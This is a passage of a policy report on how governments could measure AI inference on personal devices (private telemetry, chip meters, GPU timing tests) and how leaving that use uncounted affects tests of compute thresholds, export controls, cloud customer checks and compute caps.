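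For numerical reports, Vinjam and Narukulla would add noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharper peak. Its scale is:

noise scale = largest change one device can make ÷ ε

The formula makes heavy users hard to measure. If the software capped each device's report at 100,000 tokens a day and ε were 1, the noise in one report would have a standard deviation of about 141,000 tokens. Averaged over a million devices, the error would fall to about 141 tokens, less than 3% of the 5,000 tokens a day assumed earlier for a typical device. But a laptop that generated 2 million tokens in a day would count as only 100,000. Raising the cap to 2 million would count all of that laptop's tokens but make the noise 20 times as large.

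Detailed questions also need more devices. To report what a query was about, the software would choose from a list of K topics and name the true one with probability e^ε ÷ (e^ε + K − 1). With ε of 1.1, that probability is 0.75 for two topics, as above, but only 0.14 for 20. McDougall and colleagues rejected differential privacy for a similar reason. In their experiments, the noise spoiled the detailed distributions that chip designers need, though a national total needs much less detail than that.

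Vinjam and Narukulla offer a specification, with no deployment or test results, but Google already runs a related system. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google uses it to study AI features in the Recorder app on Pixel phones. Phones whose owners have turned on "Improve for everyone" encrypt some transcripts and upload them to a trusted execution environment, where a small language model sorts them by topic. Google receives only totals with added noise, at an ε of 1 for each user.

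Adding the noise centrally makes the results much more accurate. If each user can change a total by at most one, an ε of 1 adds a typical error of one or two users, while randomised response among 10,000 devices adds an error of about 90. But users have to trust the protected environment with their transcripts, and Lagzdin and Ramage acknowledge that current versions have known weaknesses.

*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a newer Google design that relies less on the hardware. Phones encrypt their figures so that a server can combine them but decrypt only the noisy total. Small groups of phones hold the information needed to decrypt that total. Each phone submits its data in a single message, whereas earlier versions required phones to stay online for several rounds. Google plans to use the design to check how well Android's SafetyCore service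 detects unwanted content.

Neither Google system counts how much inference phones do, but adding up token counts would be simpler than sorting transcripts by topic. ML Kit already sends Google the sizes of Gemini Nano's inputs and outputs. For apps that use such tools, a national total that protects privacy is missing mainly because no company has chosen to publish one.

### What noise cannot repair

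These methods protect the people who report, but cannot correct for the people who do not. Suppose 20% of devices refuse to report, and half of those run local models. The other 80% report accurately, apart from the deliberate noise, and show a rate of 10%. The true rate is:

0.80 × 10% + 0.20 × 50% = 18%

More volunteers would not help. With 10 million devices, the random error would be about 0.03 percentage points, and the estimate would still be 10%. If the office knew nothing about the people who refused, it could conclude only that the true rate was between 8% and 28%.

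Such a gap is likely, because many people run local models for privacy and may turn off telemetry for the same reason. Some of the programs they use, such as LM Studio, send no reports on local use.

The best remedy is to follow up with some of the people who refused. If the office approached 10,000 people and 2,000 declined, it could choose 200 of the 2,000 at random and offer them payment or a short interview. If all 200 answered truthfully, the combined estimate would be about 18%, with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. Some would refuse again, but even a partial follow-up would show whether those who did answer differed from the original volunteers.

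False reports are harder to handle. In the randomised-response example, if 1% of the devices were fakes that always said yes, the estimate would rise from 10% to 11.4%. The office could not pick out the fakes, because honest devices also give wrong answers.

### Meters built into chips

A meter in the chip could count work regardless of which program the owner used. Ansari compares three designs in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Petrie's scatters thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each with a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design seals the AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors all the instructions and data entering and leaving it.

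The cheapest design reuses counters that the H100 already has for operations, memory traffic and power. Ansari considers it the easiest to cheat, because engineers built the counters to find faults and software can access them. Ansari would use these counters where cloud companies cooperate, and the sealed processor to verify international agreements.

Home computers fit neither case. Their owners have no contract with a regulator and can tamper with the chip in private for years. Ansari expects companies that want to avoid rules to attack mainly the software, while well-funded groups might disturb the chip's voltage or read secrets from its power use. Ansari therefore wants designs in which tampering leaves evidence, as with the seals nuclear inspectors use. For home computers, checking for that evidence would mean inspecting devices in people's homes.

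A chip meter also records only arithmetic. Distinguishing a language model from a game would require more detailed data on the chip's activity, which would reveal much more about the owner.

It also could not produce figures soon. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that the mechanisms would take another 4 years to become widespread. If work began now, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and late 2034, and older devices would still be uncounted.

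### Tests based on timing and memory

Some researchers have tried to measure a chip's activity without trusting its counters, which someone in control of the computer can reset or forge. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, February 2026) tests four ways to do this. In each, a checker sends the chip a task and measures how long the answer takes. If the chip is also running a language model, the two jobs compete and the answer takes longer.

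| Test | What the chip has to do | Chip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Search by trial and error for a number that solves a puzzle | Nvidia T4 | A 2 GB language model slowed the answers, and a 9 GB model slowed them more |
| Delay function | Square very large numbers many times in a fixed order | Nvidia T4 | Times varied less than for proof of work, and competing models changed them |
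| Matrix multiplication | Multiply grids of 32,768 by 32,768 numbers | Nvidia H100 | Larger models caused longer delays |
| Memory test | Run a calculation on 60 GB of random data stored on the chip's card | Nvidia H100 | Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the computer's main memory |

The memory test gave the clearest result. A model with 72 billion parameters needed so much memory that it pushed some of the random data off the card, and the resulting delay revealed the model. The checks came at random intervals of up to two minutes, so an owner could not prepare for them. But an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory still has 20 gigabytes free during the test, enough for an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight. The test can therefore miss small models, which are the kind most people run at home.

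The first three tests also use the chip continuously, which raises its power use and leaves less capacity for the owner's work. The memory test hardly affects speed but reserves three-quarters of the card's memory. On a gaming card with 24 gigabytes, the same proportion would leave the owner 6 gigabytes.

Monfared and colleagues did not set a threshold for deciding that a chip was busy, or measure how often the tests would raise false alarms or miss real use. They describe the results as indicators, not proof. Both chips they tested were data-centre models. A late answer shows that something else is using the chip, and in a home that could easily be a game.

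The tests also work only if the chip responds. A missing response would be informative from a cloud company that had agreed to respond, because it would break the agreement, but a laptop that doesn't respond may just be switched off.

| Method | What it measures | What it exposes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary panel | Models used and tokens processed | A detailed record of each volunteer's use, to whoever runs the panel | Volunteers differ from other people; small panels miss heavy users |
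| Private software reports | Totals of whatever the software records | Very little about one person, if the privacy budget holds | People refuse, use other programs or send false reports |
| Chip meter | Operations performed | When and how hard the device works | Cannot tell AI from games; older chips have no meter; owners can tamper |
| Timing and memory tests | Whether something is competing for the chip or its memory | When the device is busy | Small models and offline devices escape; error rates are unknown |

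### Which methods Ansari rates as ready

Ansari's two 2026 surveys each rate 20 methods on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* covers controls on chips and data centres, and *Beyond Training* covers controls on inference.

| Method | Ansari's rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Currently deployable | Cloud companies already keep them |
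| Power monitoring of whole data centres | Currently deployable, for rough detection | The buildings already have meters |
| Token counts for each cloud request | Currently deployable | Four large providers already produce them |
| Operation counters built into chips | Requires research and development | Nobody has a working prototype secure enough for governance |
| Energy use for each request | Speculative | No provider offers it, and there is little research on it |

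The token rating is based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Their services already return token counts with each answer, so a regulator could quickly require those counts.

Energy accounting is much less advanced. Meters exist for buildings and individual chips, but providers do not connect the readings to individual requests. A busy chip also serves many people at once, so a provider would need a rule for dividing its power among them. Ansari thinks the rating could rise within two years if European reporting rules for data centres create enough pressure.

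Neither rating for requests covers a model on a home computer. Ansari rated the methods for large commercial providers and treats consumer hosting as a gap in coverage, because there is no company between the user and the model to issue a record. Ansari relies on hardware controls for such models, but the other survey rates chip meters as years away.

"Deployable" also means only that a commercial version exists. Ansari found that none of the 20 inference methods would be adequate against a state that ran models on its own machines. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, though a second person checked seven of the inference ratings and agreed exactly on five.

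### Counting people and catching them

A method accurate enough for statistics can still be useless for enforcement. According to Ansari, software that monitors power use, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in data centres that cooperated. If a similar program for detecting inference on home computers were equally accurate, with a 5% error rate in each direction, it would miss one in 20 computers running inference and wrongly flag one in 20 of the others.

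If 10% of devices ran models, the program would flag 14% of all devices. A statistics office that knew the error rate could correct the figure using the same kind of formula as before: (0.14 − 0.05) ÷ 0.90 = 0.10.

Suppose an inspector uses the program to search 100 million devices for 10,000 people who are breaking a rule. It would flag the devices of 9,500 rule-breakers, along with about 5 million devices whose owners had done nothing wrong. The inspector would have to investigate every flagged device, though fewer than one in 500 would belong to a rule-breaker. The real task would be harder because rule-breakers could disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against people who do.

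The two purposes also need different records. Vinjam and Narukulla's private telemetry leaves out the user's identity. For regulated businesses, their paper also proposes a signed certificate for every answer, which records the time, the device's identifier, the model, and coded fingerprints of the query and the answer. An auditor could use the certificate to trace an answer to the machine that produced it. A statistics office doesn't need that information, and collecting it would give people a good reason to refuse to take part.

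Premise 11 therefore holds for enforcement. To catch people who hide, a government would need a meter that owners could not switch off or fool, and a way to identify those owners. The premise is much weaker for statistics, because panels and noisy reports can produce useful totals without either.

### Whether reporting should be mandatory

Compulsory reporting would reduce non-response but raise legal objections that a voluntary system avoids. *Compute Monitoring*, a Note in a Harvard law journal, examines such rules under the US Constitution's protections for speech and against unreasonable searches. It argues that forcing cloud companies to hand over users' data could be an unconstitutional search, particularly if the users had encrypted it. Ansari also cites *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) for the point that privacy law can obstruct compute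 monitoring even when the technology works.

Supporters of a count can reply that a noisy total contains no prompts and reveals almost nothing about any one person. This is a strong answer to objections about content, but it does not settle whether a government may compel a device to report. A court might also give data on a private laptop more protection than data held by a cloud service, because the laptop's owner has not shared it with anyone.

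The security objection is strongest for chip meters, which would add a component that attackers could exploit and owners could not remove. Counting tokens in software that already sends telemetry adds much less risk. Protected hardware does not remove the risk entirely, because researchers regularly find new ways to extract data from it, as Gascón and Raykova acknowledge. Their design therefore encrypts individual reports even inside that hardware.

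Opponents can also object that a government could later use a compulsory meter for other purposes. Google's Recorder system partly addresses this objection. Phones allow the server to decrypt their data only for approved processing steps, and outsiders can inspect the published code, so a company could not quietly switch to a more intrusive analysis. However, a new law could require the company to release different software.

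A legal duty to report would also help least with open-source programs, where the count is weakest. Apple, Google and Microsoft would probably comply, but anyone could remove the reporting function from an open-source program and share the result. Some people who now send reports might switch to such a program. Premise 12 predicts this effect, but there is no good measurement of how large it would be. If those who switched were mostly heavy users, a compulsory count could be less accurate than a voluntary one.

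A narrower rule could require large software companies to publish noisy totals from data they already collect. This would add no new monitoring to anyone's device, but users who agreed to share data to improve a product may not have agreed to its use in government statistics. The totals would leave out programs that send no reports, though a paid panel could help estimate how much inference those programs run.

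## How the missing count affects tests of compute policies

If a government could collect a total for device inference, it could use it to help find out whether a policy worked. A policy test compares what lawmakers wanted a rule to change with what an analyst can observe. The analyst can ignore laptops if lawmakers wanted developers to report large training runs, but needs to know what people run on laptops too if the goal was for people to use less AI.

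The analyst also has to estimate what would have happened without the rule, which is hard in a market that grows this fast. Suppose cloud use would have grown from 100 units to 200 in a year without a new rule, but reached only 180 with it. The rule cut use by 20 units, even though use rose by 80.

### What laws and bills require

The rules in force and the main American proposals apply to training or releasing models, not to how much inference people run afterwards.

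| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | What brings a model or company under it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Over 10²⁵ FLOP of training, for the strictest duties on general-purpose models |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP of training |
| California's SB 53 | Enacted | Over 10²⁶ FLOP of training; revenue also matters |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill in Congress | Over 10²⁶ FLOP of training, in the July text |
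| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Internal or external use of a frontier model |

The EU counts some inference. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the Act counts all the compute developers use to improve a model before release, including "synthetic data generation". Synthetic data is material that one model generates to train another, and generating it is inference. Ansari finds that none of the EU threshold, the revoked US order and Britain's voluntary code mentions inference by models already in use. Ord says the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to account for inference compute, but describes this as concerning how well a model performs when it does more work per answer, not how much inference its customers run.

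The American states of California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most advanced models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute (AEI), describes these laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Californian and New York laws apply only to model developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed, would also have covered companies that supply computing power.

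Congress has three main proposals. One is the original FRONTIER Act, led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which trains a model on feedback about its own attempts. Its definitions, rulemaking powers and first transparency duties contain no requirement to report inference. Its heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue and its spending on development, which covers training, security and evaluation but not the cost of answering customers' requests.

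The July text would affect local models mainly when they are released. It treats publishing a model's weights as a form of deployment and as a change that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A person who later ran the model on a laptop would have nothing to report under these provisions.

Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the new version with its two rivals and find it the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced in a release carried by Targeted News Service, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline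 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting and transparency among the bill's requirements. Neither the comparison nor the sponsors' announcement mentions a duty to report inference, though short summaries could easily omit one.

### Training-compute thresholds

The most direct test of a threshold is whether developers report the training runs that cross it. A regulator can check their reports against chip purchases, cloud rentals and power use. This check normally doesn't involve inference on people's own devices, so leaving that inference out does not bias the result.

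The exception is a project that uses scattered machines to produce training data, as INTELLECT-2 did. If a similar project used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training and four times as much to generate practice answers, the total would be 1.5 × 10²⁵, above the EU threshold. A regulator who looked only at the training machines would wrongly conclude that the project was exempt. But the organisers would have to collect the answers to use them, so a regulator could ask for their records.

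A harder test is whether the threshold covers the right models. Most models that people run at home are far below it. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so an 8-billion-parameter model would take 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming 15 trillion training tokens. That is about a fourteenth of the EU threshold. A 32-billion-parameter model, which can fit on the best gaming cards, would take 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the same number of tokens. Either total could be higher if a larger model had written much of the training data.

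Ord warns that extra inference can make up for a small training run. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it did 10,000 times as much computation per answer, though such gains often level off. Ord considers a second, lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, but notes that it would complicate a simple rule. Governments could also set thresholds by capability. The EU's AI Office can already designate a model on that basis, but California's law does not allow it. Evaluators need to test small models with large amounts of inference to find out whether a threshold misses dangerous models, and counting the tokens people process at home would not help much with this.

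The count would matter to an analyst estimating what share of AI use runs on models above the line, because leaving devices out makes that share look too high. Suppose those models process 90 of every 100 tokens in data centres, and devices process another 10 tokens with small models. The true share is then 82%, not 90%. At the middle estimate given earlier, devices process only about 0.1 token for every 100 in data centres, which would lower the share by about a tenth of a percentage point.

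Even a large error in the count might not change the rule. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires officials to review the threshold at least every two years, but its update clause only allows them to raise it. If many people switched to small models on their own machines, officials could not use that clause to bring those models under the law.

### Export controls on chips

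An analyst can use customs data and company accounts to test an export control that aims to stop sales of certain chips. Aarne and Petrie judge that the US definition of AI chips, as revised in October 2023, covered the right products. Their evidence is that buyers switched from legal workarounds to smuggling.

Smuggling makes it harder to measure how much computing power a country has. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged Huang's earlier statement that he had counted every chip Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed. Diverting a fairly small number of chips can matter more than a lot of home use, because under the memory limit described earlier, a million laptops generating text day and night would do about as much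 computing as 2,000 H100s at 10% utilisation.

Device inference matters most when controls are meant to reduce AI use in the target country. People who lose access to a cloud service may run a downloaded model instead, and an analyst who misses this will overestimate the controls' effect. If the controls cut cloud use by 30 units but raise local use by 5, they reduce total use by 25 units, not 30.

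An analyst who counts only data centres can also underestimate the effect of the American controls, which cover some gaming cards. If fewer of these cards reach a country, people there may run fewer local models, and the analyst's count would miss that reduction. The scan of exposed Ollama machines did not measure use, so it cannot show whether this error or the opposite one is larger.

If a policy aims to stop a country from training the most advanced models, local use of small models hardly matters. The analyst should look for large clusters and the models trained on them.

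### Customer checks by cloud providers

A regulator can test whether cloud companies check their customers by inspecting a sample of accounts, much as bank supervisors do. Ansari notes that such checks work better for training than for inference. A customer who trains a large model is easy to identify because they rent many chips for a long job, whereas inference arrives as many small requests, many of them sent by software. In either case the evidence is in the provider's files, so the regulator doesn't need a device count to run the test.

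Lawmakers also want the checks to keep dangerous customers from using powerful AI. The number of suspicious accounts may fall partly because some customers have moved to local models. If inference on their devices isn't counted, the checks will look more effective than they are.

A national total would not correct this error. Suppose a provider turns away a customer, who then runs a model on a laptop around the clock and generates 2 million tokens a day. At the middle estimate, personal devices process 5 × 10¹¹ tokens a day, so this person would account for 0.0004% of the total. Only an investigation of that person could show what happened, and an anonymous count is designed to hide it. The customer might instead have gone to a less careful cloud company or a GPU marketplace, which would offer a stronger model than most home computers can run.

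Customer checks illustrate premise 7, that rules on AI use work through the companies that serve models. Local use weakens these checks, but counting tokens on devices would not restore the control that governments lose.

### Limits on total or inference compute

A test of a cap on computing should include device inference whenever the cap covers it, because the amount of computing is the outcome being tested. Suppose a country limits its inference to 100 units, measures 98 in data centres and knows only that devices add between 0 and 5. The true total is between 98 and 103, so nobody can tell whether the country kept to its limit, but officials who leave devices out will report that it did.

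A cap on one company is easier to test because the company can meter its own machines. The SAFE AI Act would allow CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, to require companies to limit growth in capabilities or in the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is an obvious input, and it includes the inference a company runs to generate training data. Customers' laptops would matter only if the company used them for that work.

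An international treaty to limit AI computing would have to define which chips count. Aarne and Petrie set no numerical cut-off and leave negotiators to decide which chips are powerful enough to matter, how large a cluster of chips without security processors may be, and what counts as a data centre. They expect a treaty could exempt gaming cards, subject to the light checks described earlier.

Suppose a treaty required owners to register any cluster above 10 H100-equivalents. At the average speed assumed earlier for gaming cards, a cluster would need more than 130 of them to exceed this threshold. An ordinary household would therefore be exempt without a special rule for consumer devices. A network that pooled 10,000 home computers would exceed the threshold in total, so the treaty would also have to say whether machines in different homes form a cluster.

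For data centres, Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips and a low threshold for registration, because a register costs little to run. They accept that some chips would go unregistered, and aim to reduce this unknown capacity until it is comparable to other marginal sources, such as consumer chips.

Exempting devices makes compliance easier to test, because governments no longer have to count them. But a test that leaves devices out can't show whether total AI use stayed within the level negotiators wanted. Counting devices at their rated capacity would be worse. A device generating text for one person can use very little of that capacity, so the total counted against a cap would mostly reflect how many phones people owned.

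### When measured use falls from 100 to 80

Suppose a government restricts cloud AI, and use in data centres then falls from 100 units to 80. Nobody measures local use, but analysts believe that it rose by somewhere between 0 and 25 units. The change in total use is:

change in total = −20 + rise in local use

Total use may therefore have fallen by 20 units or risen by 5, so the drop in data-centre use does not show that people used AI less.

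Device capacity may narrow the range. Suppose the units measure computing work, and 100 units is the middle estimate for language models in the cloud, equivalent to about 150,000 H100s at full speed. If all 1.2 billion devices in the earlier capacity table generated text for an hour a day, they would average about 9,000 H100-equivalents, or 6 units. Local use could then have risen by at most 6 units, so total use must have fallen by at least 14.

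This limit assumes one hour of use a day. At four hours a day, devices could supply 24 units, enough to offset the whole fall. They could also do more work than this when reading long prompts.

The same hour gives no useful limit on tokens. With a 3-billion-parameter model, those devices could generate about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens in an hour, or 60% of the daily cloud total. Total computing could therefore fall while the amount of generated text rose. Lawmakers who want to reduce AI use need to decide whether they mean computing or text before they test the rule.

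A repeated panel, which meters the same volunteers before and after the rule, could narrow the range from both ends. Comparing each device with its own earlier figure removes constant differences between devices, such as one owner always using AI more than another. If the correlation between a device's use in the two periods is 0.8, a repeated panel can measure the change as precisely as two separate samples with a tenth of their combined number of devices.

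Suppose the panel shows that local use rose by between 4 and 10 units:

| Evidence about devices | Rise in local use | Change in total use |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' initial range | 0 to 25 | −20 to +5 |
| Capacity limit of one hour a day | 0 to 6 | −20 to −14 |
| Repeated panel | 4 to 10 | −16 to −10 |
| Capacity limit and panel together | 4 to 6 | −16 to −14 |

A government would have to start the panel before the rule took effect, because volunteers recruited later could not supply a baseline. A second panel in a country without the rule would help separate the rule's effect from ordinary growth. But people who moved to local models to avoid the rule might also refuse to join, and the panel would then underestimate the shift.

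### A stable share and a growing one

An analyst can measure a trend correctly without knowing how much use happens on devices, provided that the local share of the total stays the same. The calculation is:

total after ÷ total before = (measured after ÷ measured before) × (1 − local share before) ÷ (1 − local share after)

If the share does not change, the last two terms cancel. The analyst will underestimate total use in both periods but get the percentage change right. The table shows what happened to total use when measured use fell by 20%.

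| Local share before | Local share after | Change in total use |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | −20% |
| 5% | 20% | −5% |
| 5% | 25% | +1% |
| 0.01% | 1% | −19% |

A large but stable local share therefore distorts the estimate less than a small one that grows quickly. The last row starts near the middle estimate for the local share of computing work. Even if that share grew a hundredfold, the measured fall would be nearly right.

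Local use could cancel a 20% fall in data-centre use only if its share of the total rose from almost nothing to 20%. That is higher than the 11% of computing work or 13% of tokens that devices would account for if every uncertain input favoured them. An analyst could therefore be fairly confident that a large, sudden fall in data-centre use was a real fall in the total. The analyst could be much less confident about a 1% fall, because local use would cancel it by growing from almost nothing to 1% of the total.

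National averages can hide a large shift within a small group. Suppose a rule affects only 100,000 software developers, and half of them move to local models. The group's local share could rise from 5% to 50% while the national share barely changes. An analyst testing that rule would need a panel of software developers.

### Which tests need the count

The tests below show the effect of leaving out device inference. Several concern the same policy, because a rule can fail to achieve its purpose even when everyone complies with it.

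| What the analyst wants to know | Is a device count necessary? | Effect of leaving devices out |
|---|---|---|
| Did developers report large training runs? | No, unless devices produced training data | Usually none |
| Did developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents? | No | None |
| What share of AI use runs on models above the threshold? | Yes | Share looks too high |
| Did legal sales of controlled chips fall? | No | None |
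| Did AI use fall in the country facing export controls? | Yes, for that country | Controls usually look too effective, but can look too weak if they also reduce gaming cards |
| Did cloud companies check their customers? | No | None |
| Did people refused by cloud companies stop using AI? | A total is not enough; the analyst must trace individuals | Checks look too effective |
| Did one company stay under its compute limit? | Only for devices that work for the company | Usually none |
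| Did a country stay under a limit that includes devices? | Yes | Compliance looks better than it is |

Most duties in current laws and bills fall in the rows that need no count. A regulator can check whether a company tested its model, published its safety plan or reported an accident without knowing how much people use AI on their own devices. A government needs the count when it claims that a rule reduced total AI use or computing.

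### Whether risk depends on the volume of use

Critics can object that governments should not care much about total inference, because risk depends on what a model can do. The original FRONTIER Act takes this approach. It defines catastrophic risk by a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, rather than by the number of tokens a model processes (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

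This is a strong objection to using a token count to measure catastrophic risk, and it supports premise 13, that the amount of computing is a poor guide to harm. But many smaller harms grow with use. A million frauds of $5,000 each would cost victims $5 billion, five times the bill's limit, although each fraud would fall far below it. A court might treat frauds by one gang as a single incident, but probably not frauds by thousands of unconnected people.

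Energy use grows with volume too. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues compare training and inference for the open-weight model BLOOM. Training caused emissions equivalent to 50.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and each answer at least 368 milligrams, so about 137 million answers would match the training. A service handling a billion requests a day would reach that number in just over three hours. They also warn that making models more efficient may increase AI use so much that total energy use rises. To test for this, an analyst needs to know both how much people use AI and how efficient it is. Without a device count, a country can still measure its total electricity demand, because electricity meters include the power that home devices use, but it cannot tell how much of that demand is due to AI.

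Economic effects also depend on volume. Ord treats the number of copies of a model that can run at once as important for the model's immediate effect on the world. If each copy needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks. An economist who measured AI's effect on office work from cloud sales alone would miss a company that drafted all its letters on its own PCs.

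Volume can affect catastrophic risk too, through the number of people who have a dangerous capability:

expected successful attacks = users with a capable model × share who attempt an attack × chance that an attempt succeeds

If one user in 10 million attempted an attack and one attempt in ten succeeded, there would be an average of 0.1 successful attacks among 10 million users and one among 100 million. The chance of success depends largely on the model's capability, and it is zero for a harmless model, however many people use it. But once a model is dangerous, the number of people who can run it matters, even if each of them uses it only once. To estimate this risk, a survey of how many people have such a model and a machine that can run it would be more useful than a count of tokens.
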